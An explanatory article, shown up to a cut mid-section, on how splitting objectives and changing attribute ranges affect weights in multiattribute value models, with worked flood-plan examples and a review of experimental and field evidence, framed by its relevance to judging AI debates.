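# How Splitting Objectives and Changing Ranges Shift Value Weights, and What This Means for AI Debate

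## What is a value weight, and what should leave it unchanged?

AI debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game. Two AI systems each answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. The method depends on the hope that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge can reach correct verdicts on questions they could not have answered alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight.

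Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can check these factual claims. But the judge must also rank the two destinations once the facts are in, and that ranking depends on how much the judge cares about warm weather, nice beaches and the price of the flight. Similarly, two judges of a public policy debate can accept every factual claim and still reach opposite verdicts, because one puts more weight on cost and the other on wildlife. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could trust debate to settle whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises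 a related worry that a debate may verify the right proposition and still leave the judge with a reading of the evidence that a debater chose strategically.

### The additive model

Decision analysis tries to put this kind of weighing into numbers. Its standard tool for choices with several goals is the additive value model. For example, a town might have to choose between two flood plans. A levee would cost $120 million, protect 500 homes and keep 80 hectares of habitat. A restored wetland would cost $160 million, protect 600 homes and keep 320 hectares.

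The town has three objectives, meaning things it wants more or less of: low cost, safe homes and wildlife habitat. Each has one attribute, the measured item that tracks it (dollars, homes, hectares). Each attribute has a scale with a worst and a best level, and the distance between those levels is its range. The model turns every level into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), multiplies the score by a weight, and adds up the results:

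v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is a plan, xᵢ is its level on attribute i, vᵢ converts that level into a score, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. The weights sum to one. In the flood example the scales are linear, so a cost of $120 million, four fifths of the way from $200 million down to $100 million, scores 0.8.

| | Cost | Homes protected | Habitat kept | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
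| Scale, worst to best | $200m to $100m | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 400 ha | |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Levee plan | $120m (0.8) | 500 (0.5) | 80 ha (0.2) | 0.59 |
| Wetland plan | $160m (0.4) | 600 (0.6) | 320 ha (0.8) | 0.54 |

The levee gets 0.40 from cost, 0.15 from homes and 0.04 from habitat. The wetland gets 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. The levee's total is higher by 0.05, though cost is the only objective on which it scores higher.

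A weight reflects the relative importance of the change from an attribute's worst level to its best, as Pöyhönen (1998) explains in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*. The weight of 0.5 on cost therefore means that saving $100 million is worth as much to the town as protecting 1,000 homes and keeping 400 hectares (0.3 plus 0.2), not that cost is "half of what matters" in general. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares weights to exchange rates between currencies, and the comparison can be taken literally. One million dollars is worth 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005 on the overall scale, one home 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0003, and one hectare 0.2 ÷ 400 = 0.0005, so the town is willing to pay $60,000 to protect a home and $100,000 to keep a hectare. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls these value trade-offs, meaning how much of one objective makes up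 for a loss on another.

The exchange rates lead to the same conclusion without any scores. The wetland's 100 extra homes are worth $6 million and its 240 extra hectares are worth $24 million, so it provides $30 million of extra benefit for $40 million of extra cost. The $10 million shortfall is equivalent to the earlier difference of 0.05.

Adding scores in this way is valid only under mutual preferential independence, which means that the rate at which the judge would trade any two attributes against each other must not depend on the level of a third. The sum the town would pay to protect one more home has to be the same whether the plan keeps 20 hectares of habitat or 380. Everyday preferences often fail this test. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, and for whom the pool matters much less once there is a park. The usual fix is to replace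 both attributes with the broader one the buyer cares about, a place to exercise. Sometimes no such replacement exists. Health economists multiply years of life by a quality factor instead of adding the two, because an extension of zero length has no value however good the health would have been.

According to the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), someone who won't compare two criteria because "it depends" on a third probably has preferences that are not additive. Pöyhönen says that the additivity condition often fails and that most analysts never check it. They assume additivity because it is simple and gives the weights an intuitive meaning. The flood example also assumes it.

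### How people set weights

A judge can consider three attributes at once, but real decisions may involve dozens. Analysts then arrange them in a value tree, a diagram that breaks broad objectives down into attributes. Pöyhönen shows one for traffic plans in the Helsinki area. Its three main branches are personal service, environment, and socio-economic influences, with ten attributes below them, such as travelling comfort and pollution.

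There are two ways to weight a tree. In flat weighting (the literature says "non-hierarchical"), the judge weights all the lowest-level attributes together, and the weight of a broad objective is the sum of its attributes' weights. In hierarchical weighting, the judge compares only the items within one branch and level at a time, and the analyst multiplies the results down the tree. Pöyhönen works through a tree with two objectives and five attributes. The judge gives the objectives weights of 0.70 and 0.30, then divides the first branch 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the second 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying down gives final weights of 0.35, 0.21, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.12. If the judge had produced those five weights by flat weighting, adding them within each branch would give the same 0.70 and 0.30. A judge with settled and consistent values therefore gets the same weights from either procedure.

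According to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, most analysts work hierarchically because it requires fewer comparisons at once. They recommend starting at the bottom of the hierarchy, where people can see more clearly what range of outcomes each item covers. A judge comparing "environment" with "socio-economic influences" can easily lose sight of the hectares and dollars behind those labels.

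The analyst also has to choose what to ask. The most obvious approach is direct importance weighting, which means asking how important cost is and how important habitat is. Morton considers such questions meaningless without amounts. "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no answer until someone states how much money and how many lives. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government supplement to the Treasury's handbook on appraising public spending, makes the same point with the example of a family choosing a car. Asked in the abstract, the family would give safety a high weight, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should have very little weight. People readily answer the abstract question, and Pöyhönen infers that they attach some intuitive meaning to importance, though not necessarily one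 that reflects the range at stake.

In swing weighting, the judge compares improvements across each attribute's full range. The analyst describes a flood plan that is as bad as possible on every attribute. It costs $200 million, protects no homes and keeps no habitat. The analyst then asks which one attribute the judge would move to its best level. If the judge picks cost, the analyst gives that swing 100 points. Relative to that, the judge might rate going from 0 to 1,000 protected homes at 60 points and going from 0 to 400 hectares of habitat at 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for homes and 0.2 for habitat.

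In trade-off weighting, the analyst looks for two changes that the judge finds equally good, so the judge never has to assign points. Starting again from the worst plan, the analyst asks how large a saving would be as good as gaining the full 400 hectares. If the answer is $40 million, habitat's weight is 40/100 of cost's, or 0.2. Morton applies both procedures to a house purchase. The buyer first judges the swing from 500 to 700 square feet to be worth half the swing from £220,000 to £120,000. In the trade-off version, the buyer values the extra space as much as a price cut from £220,000 to £180,000. The buyer's value curve puts £180,000 halfway up the cost scale, so space's weight is again half of cost's. In theory the two procedures should agree, and if they had not, the analyst would have needed to question the buyer again.

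### Splitting an objective

Nothing so far determines how finely the town should divide its objectives. Suppose someone splits habitat into two attributes, marsh and floodplain woodland. Marsh can range from 0 to 240 hectares and woodland from 0 to 160, so together they cover the same 400 hectares as before. If the judge values a hectare of either kind at 0.0005, the full marsh scale is worth 240 × 0.0005 = 0.12 and the full woodland scale is worth 160 × 0.0005 = 0.08. These add up to 0.20, the weight habitat had before it was split.

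The two part-weights must sum to 0.20 even if a hectare of marsh and a hectare of woodland are not equally valuable. Moving marsh and woodland together from their worst levels to their best is physically the same change as moving habitat from its worst level to its best. In the additive model, this change adds 0.20 to overall value when habitat is a single objective, and adds the sum of the part-weights when habitat is split. Because the change is the same, the two amounts must be equal, whether the judge divides the weight into 0.12 and 0.08 or into 0.15 and 0.05. Pöyhönen treats this as true by definition, since the weight of a higher-level objective is the sum of the attribute weights beneath it, and says that dividing an attribute should leave the weights as they were.

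The verdict doesn't change either. Suppose the levee's 80 hectares are 60 of marsh and 20 of woodland, and the wetland plan's 320 are 200 of marsh and 120 of woodland. With weights of 0.12 for marsh and 0.08 for woodland, the levee scores 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 on habitat and the wetland plan scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, as in the original table.

The requirement applies only where the parts cover the same ground as the whole and do not overlap. Splitting habitat into "marsh", "woodland" and "land for wetland birds" would count many hectares twice, and Morton rules this out by asking that criteria not duplicate one another. Adding something the judge had never considered, such as flood damage downstream, introduces a new objective that deserves its own weight. The case is harder when a judge reads the longer list and realises that "habitat" included woodland all along. Raising the weight may then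 be reasonable, but the higher weight should remain when the analyst combines the two lines again, since the judge now knows what the single line contains. If the weight drops back, the increase came from the layout.

People often break this requirement, and *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists the resulting distortions among those that are hard to correct.

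### Changing a range

Splitting should leave an objective's total weight alone. A change of range should move it, and by a definite amount.

Every plan keeps between 80 and 320 hectares, so an analyst might reasonably shorten the habitat scale to that range, reducing it from 400 hectares to 240. Each hectare is still worth 0.0005, so the swing from worst to best is now worth 240 × 0.0005 = 0.12, and habitat's weight must drop from 0.20 to 0.12. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, states the general rule for linear scales, which is that the new weight equals the old weight multiplied by r/R, where R is the old range and r the new one. Here that is 0.20 × 240/400 = 0.12.

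The three weights now sum to 0.92, and dividing each by 0.92 restores the total to one. Cost becomes 0.543, homes 0.326 and habitat 0.130. Cost's weight has risen even though its scale has not changed, which is a good reason not to read a single weight in isolation. The ratio of cost to homes is still five to three, and a hectare is still worth $100,000.

The scores change too. On the shorter scale, the levee's 80 hectares score 0 and the wetland's 320 score 1. Before renormalising, the levee totals 0.55 and the wetland 0.50. Both totals are 0.04 lower because they no longer count the first 80 hectares, which both plans keep, so the gap is still 0.05. Dividing by 0.92 to renormalise gives about 0.60 for the levee and 0.54 for the wetland, so the levee still ranks first.

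Analysts change ranges all the time, often without intending to influence anyone. Monat distinguishes a local scale, whose ends are the best and worst options on the list, from a global scale, whose ends come from the decision-maker's wider experience or aspirations. He gives the example of three televisions priced at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. On a ten-point local scale, the cheapest scores 10 and the most expensive 0. On a global scale from $6,000 to $4,000, they score 4.75 and 4. The local scale covers $150 and the global one $2,000, so price should have only 7.5 per cent as much weight on the local scale as on the global one before renormalising. Adding an option can also widen a local scale, as in Marttunen and colleagues' example of a new alternative that increases the range of costs from €100,000 to €500,000 while every other range stays the same. On a linear scale, the cost weight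 should then grow fivefold before renormalising.

When value does not rise in a straight line, the size of the correction depends on which part of the scale is kept. The house buyer in Morton's example gets half the value of the whole cost scale from the first £40,000 off the top price of £220,000, and the other half from the next £60,000. Shortening the scale to £180,000–£220,000 removes 60 per cent of the range but only half of the value, so the weight should fall by half. As with the hectares, a given change keeps the same value, and the weight adjusts in proportion to the value the scale still covers.

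Marttunen and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people in experiments adjust their weights too little when ranges change. In the flood example, a judge who leaves the habitat weight at 0.20 after the range has shrunk to 240 hectares, with the cost weight still at 0.5, now values each hectare at about $167,000. That is two thirds more than before, though nobody has given a reason to value a hectare more.

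## What happens to an objective's weight when it is split into parts?

Under the additive model, if habitat has a weight of 0.20 and is split into marsh and woodland, the weights of the two parts must add up to 0.20. An experimenter can test whether people's weights do this by collecting weights for two trees, one with habitat as a single attribute and one with marsh and woodland in its place, and comparing habitat's weight with the sum of the weights for marsh and woodland. If that sum is 0.28, the splitting effect is 0.08. Because all weights sum to one, cost and homes have together lost 0.08, even though neither changed.

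Experimenters can run the comparison in two ways. In the first, the same people weight both trees, so they may work out what the test is about. Marttunen and colleagues mention a 2008 experiment by Hämäläinen and Alaja in which some students treated the task as an arithmetic exercise and tried to keep the totals equal. In the second, separate groups weight different trees, so nobody sees both versions. But the experimenter can then compare only the groups' averages, which became the main objection to the early results.

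### Experiments with flat weighting

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave subjects value trees with the same three objectives, specified by three, four, five or six attributes. With three attributes, each objective has one. Each further attribute describes an objective in more detail without adding anything new to care about, so an objective's total weight should be the same in every tree.

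The subjects gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree than to the less detailed ones. Weber and colleagues call the finding robust because it appeared with several weighting techniques, and they explain it by the greater salience of attributes that are listed in detail. Their subjects were students, as in the other early experiments on tree structure that Pöyhönen reviews.

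The size of the effect depended somewhat on the technique. In most techniques, such as direct importance weighting and swing weighting, the judge gives a number to each attribute. Weber and colleagues also used holistic techniques, in which the judge rates complete options without saying how important each attribute is, and the analyst works out the weights from those ratings. Suppose two flood plans cost the same and protect the same number of homes, but one keeps 80 hectares of habitat (a score of 0.2) and the other keeps 320 (0.8). If the judge rates both plans out of 100 and gives the second 12 points more, a score difference of 0.6 is worth 0.12 of overall value, so habitat's weight must be 0.12 ÷ 0.6 = 0.20.

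Holistic techniques reduced the overweighting of detailed parts but did not remove it. Weber and colleagues describe them as only "somewhat less" affected than the other kind of technique. A judge who rates whole plans still reads a description that gives habitat either one line or two, and the second line apparently still has some influence.

Marttunen and colleagues report that, in the data of Weber and colleagues, subjects weighted the attributes unevenly, and the ratio between the largest and the smallest weight grew considerably as the number of attributes increased. The subjects were therefore not simply giving every line about the same number, which would make an objective with two lines weigh twice as much as an objective with one. They were clearly expressing preferences, which the layout distorted but did not replace.

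Borcherding and von Winterfeldt published a second experiment in the same year. According to Marttunen and colleagues, a large number of people weighted different versions of a value tree in which different objectives were split. Split and unsplit objectives again got different weights. Borcherding and von Winterfeldt also varied how high in the tree an objective appeared, and found that an objective gets more weight at a higher level. This result concerns hierarchical weighting, where it is closely related to the splitting effect.

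### Do the averages describe anyone?

For ten years the evidence consisted mostly of averages over large groups. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) reanalysed data from earlier experiments and argued that such averages cannot support conclusions about individual judges, because average weights tend to approach equal weights whatever the individuals think.

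For example, suppose three townspeople weight cost, homes and habitat. The first gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the second 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the third 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average weight of every objective is 0.33. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the town values all three equally, even though each person has one dominant concern.

Pöyhönen illustrates the problem with data from a later experiment, on a tree where objective A has two attributes and objective B has four. When the subjects weighted the two objectives directly, the averages were nearly even, at 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B. When they weighted the six attributes, the average weights ranged from 0.11 to 0.21 and added up to 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, close to the 0.33 and 0.67 that six equal weights would have given. But one subject was almost perfectly consistent, giving B 0.77 when weighting the objectives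 and 0.79 when weighting the attributes. This person's attribute weights were also far from even, ranging from 0.07 to 0.23.

The objection does not make the effect disappear, however. If every judge's part-weights added up to that judge's original weight, the average part-weights would also add up to the average original weight, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Averaging can hide a splitting effect, but it cannot produce one from a group of consistent judges. A gap such as the one between 0.64 and roughly a half therefore means that at least some people changed their weights. (With two separate groups, the gap could also come from a chance difference between them, which is why a significance test is needed.)

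The averages don't show how many people changed their weights, by how much, or in which direction. Suppose ten judges each give habitat a weight of 0.20 as a single attribute, and when it is split into marsh and woodland, the two weights add up to 0.24 on average. All ten judges may have moved to 0.24, eight may have stayed at 0.20 while two rose to 0.40, or six may have risen to 0.30 while four fell to 0.15. Predicting how splitting will affect a particular judge requires knowing which of these happened.

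Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen made a further point about methods that use only the rank order of the attributes. With such a method, the weights can change after a split even if the judge is completely consistent. They discuss SMARTER, a shortcut in which the judge ranks the attributes and a formula supplies the numbers. With n attributes, the one in place k gets the weight

wₖ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

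In the flood example, the judge ranks cost first, homes second and habitat third, and the formula gives them weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. If we split habitat into marsh and woodland, worth 0.12 and 0.08 to this judge, the ranking becomes cost, homes, marsh, woodland, and the weights become 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Habitat's total weight rises from 0.11 to 0.21 entirely because of the formula, since the judge's values haven't changed.

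The same formula can also sharply reduce a leading objective's weight if a split pushes it out of first place. Suppose the analyst leaves habitat whole and splits cost, which is worth 0.50 to the judge, into construction at 0.26 and upkeep at 0.24. Homes, at 0.30, now ranks first. Construction and upkeep rank second and third and get weights of 0.27 and 0.15, so cost's total weight drops from 0.61 to 0.42.

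Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, then tested individuals in an experiment. Splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight, and changing the structure of the tree could also change the order in which a subject ranked the attributes. Pöyhönen adds, in a summary of the same work, that the changes depended on the person and on the tree. The biases appeared in individual subjects and not only in averages, but their direction was less regular than the averages had suggested. The three researchers attribute the pattern partly to people giving numbers that mostly reflect the rank of the attributes, in which case ordinary judges would behave a little like the SMARTER formula.

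We can therefore predict from Weber and colleagues' result that, in a large group that weights attributes one by one, the more detailed objective will probably gain weight on average. The same prediction is reasonable for a single judge, but some judges will give that objective less weight.

### Why hierarchical weighting can reverse the effect

All of this evidence comes mainly from flat weighting. In hierarchical weighting, the more common procedure, the number of attributes affects the weights differently.

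Marttunen and colleagues give an example with two objectives. A has two attributes and B has five, and the judge considers all seven equally important. Each attribute should then have a weight of 1/7, or about 0.14. To get there by hierarchical weighting, the judge has to give B two and a half times as much weight as A. That requires keeping in mind how many attributes lie under each heading, along with their ranges, while comparing two short labels. Marttunen and colleagues also cite an observation by Hobbs and Meier that people seem to avoid very high and very low weights for main objectives. A judge who plays safe and gives A and B the same weight ends up with these numbers:

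| | A (two attributes) | B (five attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weighting, all attributes equal | 0.29 in total, 0.14 each | 0.71 in total, 0.14 each |
| Hierarchical weighting, both objectives equal | 0.50 in total, 0.25 each | 0.50 in total, 0.10 each |

An attribute under B now counts for less than half as much as an attribute under A, though the judge considers them equally important. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. In hierarchical weighting, the more attributes an objective has, the less weight each of them gets. They say it resembles the splitting effect but shifts the weights in the opposite direction.

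Whether a row of the table is wrong depends on what the judge values. If the judge cares equally about all seven attributes, the first row is right and the second gives B too little weight. If the judge cares equally about A and B as wholes, the second row is right and the first gives B 0.21 too much, only because B has more attributes. In both procedures, a judge who tends towards equal numbers will produce weights that depend on how the attributes are laid out. Flat weighting then favours the objective with more attributes, and hierarchical weighting favours attributes that share their objective with fewer others.

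The splitting effect is also a change in an objective's total weight, while the asymmetry bias is a difference in weight between single attributes in different branches. Even with a large splitting effect, each part normally weighs less than the undivided objective did. For example, habitat's total weight might rise from 0.20 to 0.28 when it is split into marsh (0.16) and woodland (0.12).

Hierarchical weighting offers some protection against the effects of splitting. If the town first weights cost, homes and habitat and gives habitat 0.20, the parts of habitat will share that 0.20 whether an analyst divides it into two attributes or ten. But a judge who can see ten attributes under habitat may give habitat more weight. Marttunen and colleagues cite the 2001 experiment as evidence that splitting can affect hierarchical weights too. They also list several applied projects in which the analysts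 hid the lower levels until the participants had weighted the main objectives.

The protection also fails if someone moves the parts up a level. Suppose the town's tree lists marsh and woodland as main objectives beside cost and homes, instead of putting them under a habitat heading. Borcherding and von Winterfeldt's finding implies that the two will together get more weight than habitat would have got as a single main objective with both underneath. Marttunen and colleagues note that two later studies found the same. The result makes sense if one thinks of the top level as a flat list, because moving marsh and woodland up splits habitat there, and the judge again compares four objectives instead of three.

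One of those later studies, Jacobi and Hobbs's *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, models judges as starting from equal weights within each group of items and adjusting too little. The model can fit both rows of the table, since judges would start from equal weights across seven items in flat weighting and across two in hierarchical weighting.

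Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987), in *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, asked 37 people without expert knowledge to judge the importance of attributes for a choice between nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the hierarchical weights had a higher variance than the nonhierarchical ones in this experiment and in two others that compared the procedures. This is partly because hierarchical weighting multiplies the weights from each level. A judge who divides the objectives 0.7 to 0.3, and then divides each branch 0.7 to 0.3, gets attribute weights of 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. The largest is more than five times the smallest, though the judge never rated anything more than two and a third times as important as anything else.

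Stillwell and colleagues give a reason to distrust the upper-level judgments, and Marttunen and colleagues repeat it. An abstract label such as "environment" may not mean the same thing to a judge as the concrete attributes beneath it. So when flat and hierarchical weights disagree, we can't assume that the hierarchical ones are accurate.

### Weights from real decisions

Students who weight attributes for a hypothetical choice have little reason to think hard about their answers, so Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in published applications. They collected 61 cases from 59 papers on environmental and energy decisions in 25 countries, including 22 cases on water management and 15 on energy planning. The trees had 3 to 51 attributes, with an average of 14.6, and only five were symmetrical, with the same number of attributes in every branch.

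The cases contained 230 weight profiles, each a complete set of weights from one participant or averaged over a group. Most papers used hierarchical weighting. Only one reported flat weighting, and the procedure was unclear in eight others. The collection therefore provides evidence about the asymmetry bias but can hardly test the splitting effect in the form that Weber and colleagues studied.

For their main test, Marttunen and colleagues selected 23 cases with asymmetric trees and several weight profiles each, 103 profiles in all. In each profile, they compared the average attribute weight in the branch with the fewest attributes to that in the branch with the most. The smallest branch had the higher average in 71 per cent of the profiles, and the difference was statistically significant. In 32 per cent of the profiles, the ratio between the average weights was within 30 per cent of the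 ratio between the bran
sizes. If the large branch had four times as many attributes, for instance, each had about a quarter of the weight of an attribute in the small branch, so the two branches had roughly the same total weight.

In 20 profiles, the single heaviest attribute belonged to an objective that did not have the highest weight among the main objectives. In 17 of those 20, it was in the smallest branch, where the fewest attributes shared the objective's weight.

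The asymmetry bias would produce these results, but so could consistent judges. Someone who gives habitat a weight of 0.20 should give marsh and woodland less than 0.20 each if those are its two attributes, and less still if it has five. Small weights in a large branch are a mistake only if the attributes deserve more, and the published weights don't show whether they do. An analyst who divides one objective very finely may well produce attributes that each matter little. Marttunen and colleagues say that the participants' true preferences cannot be determined from the cases, and that when the total is fixed, the share per item necessarily falls as items are added.

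The rough equality of the branch totals is more suggestive, since there is no obvious reason why a branch with two attributes and a branch with eight should so often deserve the same weight. But averaging may explain part of it. Only 12 of the 61 cases reported individual participants' weights, while most of the others reported averages for groups or for everyone involved. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's warning also applies here. If some participants care mostly about one branch and some mostly about the other, averaging will bring the branch weights closer together even if no participant treated the branches as equal.

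### Do people just give equal weights?

If judges had a strong bias towards equal weights, the main objectives in a tree should have similar weights. Marttunen and colleagues tested this on ten cases with two to four main objectives, which contained 96 profiles. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. Only 5 per cent of the profiles had a lowest weight more than 0.8 times the highest. They also examined 12 cases whose main objectives were economic, social and environmental, where a judge might easily give each a third. The lowest weight was more than three quarters of the highest in only five of the 55 profiles from these cases. They concluded that there was no evidence for an equalising bias.

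This is good evidence that people who care about a decision don't simply give every objective the same weight, particularly as many of the profiles were averages, which should look more even than individual answers. But people could still shift their weights partway towards equality. A participant whose settled weights were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 might answer 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, which is still clearly unequal even though the smallest weight has doubled. Detecting this shift would require comparing answers across two layouts of the same tree, or against an independent measure of what the person values, and the field cases include neither comparison.

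Long lists of attributes cause another problem, whatever the judge's tendencies. The heaviest attribute had an average weight of 0.40 in cases with at most five attributes, but only 0.18 in cases with more than 15. In three projects with 17 to 27 attributes, the five to eight lightest attributes together weighed as much as the heaviest one. Marttunen and colleagues say the participants may have wanted this, but they see a risk that many minor items will override the most important objective.

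Some weighting methods make that outcome unavoidable. Twenty of the 61 cases used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which the judge compares items in pairs and states how many times more important one is than the other. The usual scale stops at nine. An attribute rated nine times as important as each of three others gets a weight of 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. If someone splits those three into nine, the same attribute can get no more than 9/(9 + 9) = 0.50, even if the judge considers it far more important than all the rest together.

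Two other patterns in the field cases resemble the laboratory findings. Cost had an average weight of 0.15 where it was a main objective and 0.10 where it was lower in the tree, which agrees with Borcherding and von Winterfeldt's finding about level. Environmental objectives also outweighed economic ones, by 0.38 to 0.22 on average, in trees that tended to contain more environmental attributes than economic ones (5.7 against 3.1). Both patterns could have other causes. Analysts may put cost at the top in decisions where money really matters more. As for the environmental weights, many participants were there because they were concerned about environmental and social impacts, and few would have had to pay for the project. Marttunen and colleagues mention the number of attributes as only a partial explanation, since in hierarchical weighting it does not directly affect an objective's total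 weight.

### How firm is the evidence?

Marttunen and colleagues found five studies of the splitting effect, and all five reported different weights for split and unsplit objectives. In one of them, Hämäläinen and Alaja's 2008 experiment, the effect persisted when participants had been told to avoid it. A separate study that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen published in 2000 found the same. The 1998 paper by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen reused earlier data, so the five studies are not all independent experiments.

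There seems to have been little new work since. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, list seven publications on the splitting effect, the most recent from 2008. Their own experiment tested a different bias, anchoring. University students weighted attributes for a choice between modes of transport, using two methods. In SMART, the judge gives 10 points to the least important attribute and works upwards. In swing weighting, the judge gives 100 points to the most important attribute and works downwards. Swing weighting produced higher weights for the least important attributes and lower weights for the most important ones than SMART did. Rezaei and colleagues argue, partly from earlier studies, that both methods give minor attributes too much weight.

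If they are right, splitting should tend to raise an objective's total weight, because it replaces one larger attribute with several minor ones. Marsh at 0.12 and woodland at 0.08 would each get slightly too much weight, and habitat's total would include both errors. But the students never weighted both a split and an unsplit version of the same objective, so the experiment supports a possible mechanism without replicating the effect.

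The evidence is strongest for groups that weight a flat list without help. Pöyhönen expects the biases to carry over to surveys because surveys closely resemble the laboratory set-up, with people answering weighting questions on paper and nobody discussing the answers with them. The evidence is weaker for decisions in which an analyst questions the participants and lets them revise their weights. When Pöyhönen wrote, nobody had reported splitting effects from such projects, but she adds that nobody had checked for them.

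How an objective's weight changes depends on where the split happens. If the town divides habitat into marsh and woodland on a flat list, their combined weight will probably be higher on average than habitat's was, though some judges will lower it. If the town keeps the habitat heading, which the judges have already weighted, and lists marsh and woodland under it, the total stays the same and is divided between them. Moving them up to the same level as cost and homes should again raise their combined weight.

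## Why does splitting change the weight?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Weber and colleagues think that details come to mind more easily once someone has listed them. Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, argue that judges start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Pöyhönen thinks that judges' numbers mostly reflect the order of the attributes, and that making the weights sum to one then produces the splitting effect. All three could be partly right, but they differ on how much weight a split adds and whether it can take weight away.

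### Listed details come to mind

Someone who reads "habitat" may picture the marsh and forget the woodland. Once woodland has its own line, the judge has to give it a weight. If this is why splitting raises the total weight, the increase should be largest when the original label brought few of the parts to mind.

Research on probability has a close parallel, called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", yet people generally judge the longer description to be more probable. In the theory, each description has a level of support, written s, which depends on the evidence the judge thinks of. The judged probability of a hypothesis H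 against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Spelling out H increases s(H) and so raises the judged probability of H, while spelling out A lowers that probability. Tversky and Koehler report experiments that confirm both predictions.

The same arithmetic would produce a splitting effect in weights. Suppose cost has a support of 50, homes 30 and habitat 20, so habitat's weight is 20/100 = 0.20. If listing marsh and woodland separately brings their combined support to 25, habitat's weight rises to 25/105, or about 0.24. The weights of cost and homes fall to about 0.48 and 0.29, but the ratio between them is still five to three.

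A theory of probability need not apply to weights, though, because weights measure value. Van Boven and Epley (2003) extended the effect to evaluation in *The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments*. In one experiment, they asked people what penalty an oil refinery deserved. A penalty is not a share of a fixed total, so an unpacking effect there can't come from making the answers sum to one.

But Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that unpacking an event can often make it seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. The added detail makes the event harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. If weights work the same way, an ecologist who already thinks of marsh and woodland when she reads "habitat" might give the two separate lines less weight together than she would give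 the single one. Salience could then explain the decreases that Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found in 2001. However, if salience can explain both increases and decreases, it predicts very little unless the experimenter first measures what each judge already has in mind.

A separate problem is that the formula makes the judged probabilities of H and A sum to exactly one when they are the only possibilities. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which such pairs sometimes sum to more than one and sometimes to less. This is evidence against the exact formula, but less clearly against the idea that listed details come to mind.

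Von Winterfeldt, one of Weber's co-authors in 1988, later classified the splitting effect in a way that fits the salience explanation less well. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt attribute errors of recall to automatic mental associations, but they place splitting, along with anchoring and equal weighting, among the errors people make when they turn what they perceive into a response. Although this classification is not new evidence, it suggests looking at how judges arrive at their numbers.

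### Judges start from equal weights

Jacobi and Hobbs treat weighting as a case of anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut in which people start from a convenient number and adjust it too little. In their account, people start from equal shares, so their final weights are closer together than they should be.

A simplified formula, which is not Jacobi and Hobbs's own model, shows how this leads to a splitting effect:

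stated weight = (1 − λ) × true weight + λ/n

Here n is the number of attributes on the list, and λ (lambda) is the strength of the pull towards equal weights. The judge states the true weights if λ is 0 and gives every attribute a weight of 1/n if λ is 1. The table uses λ = 0.2 and the true weights from the flood example, first with habitat as a single attribute (n = 3) and then with habitat split into four equally valuable parts (n = 6).

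| | True weight | Stated weight, habitat whole | Stated weight, habitat in four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.50 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| Homes | 0.30 | 0.307 | 0.273 |
| Habitat, total | 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.293 |

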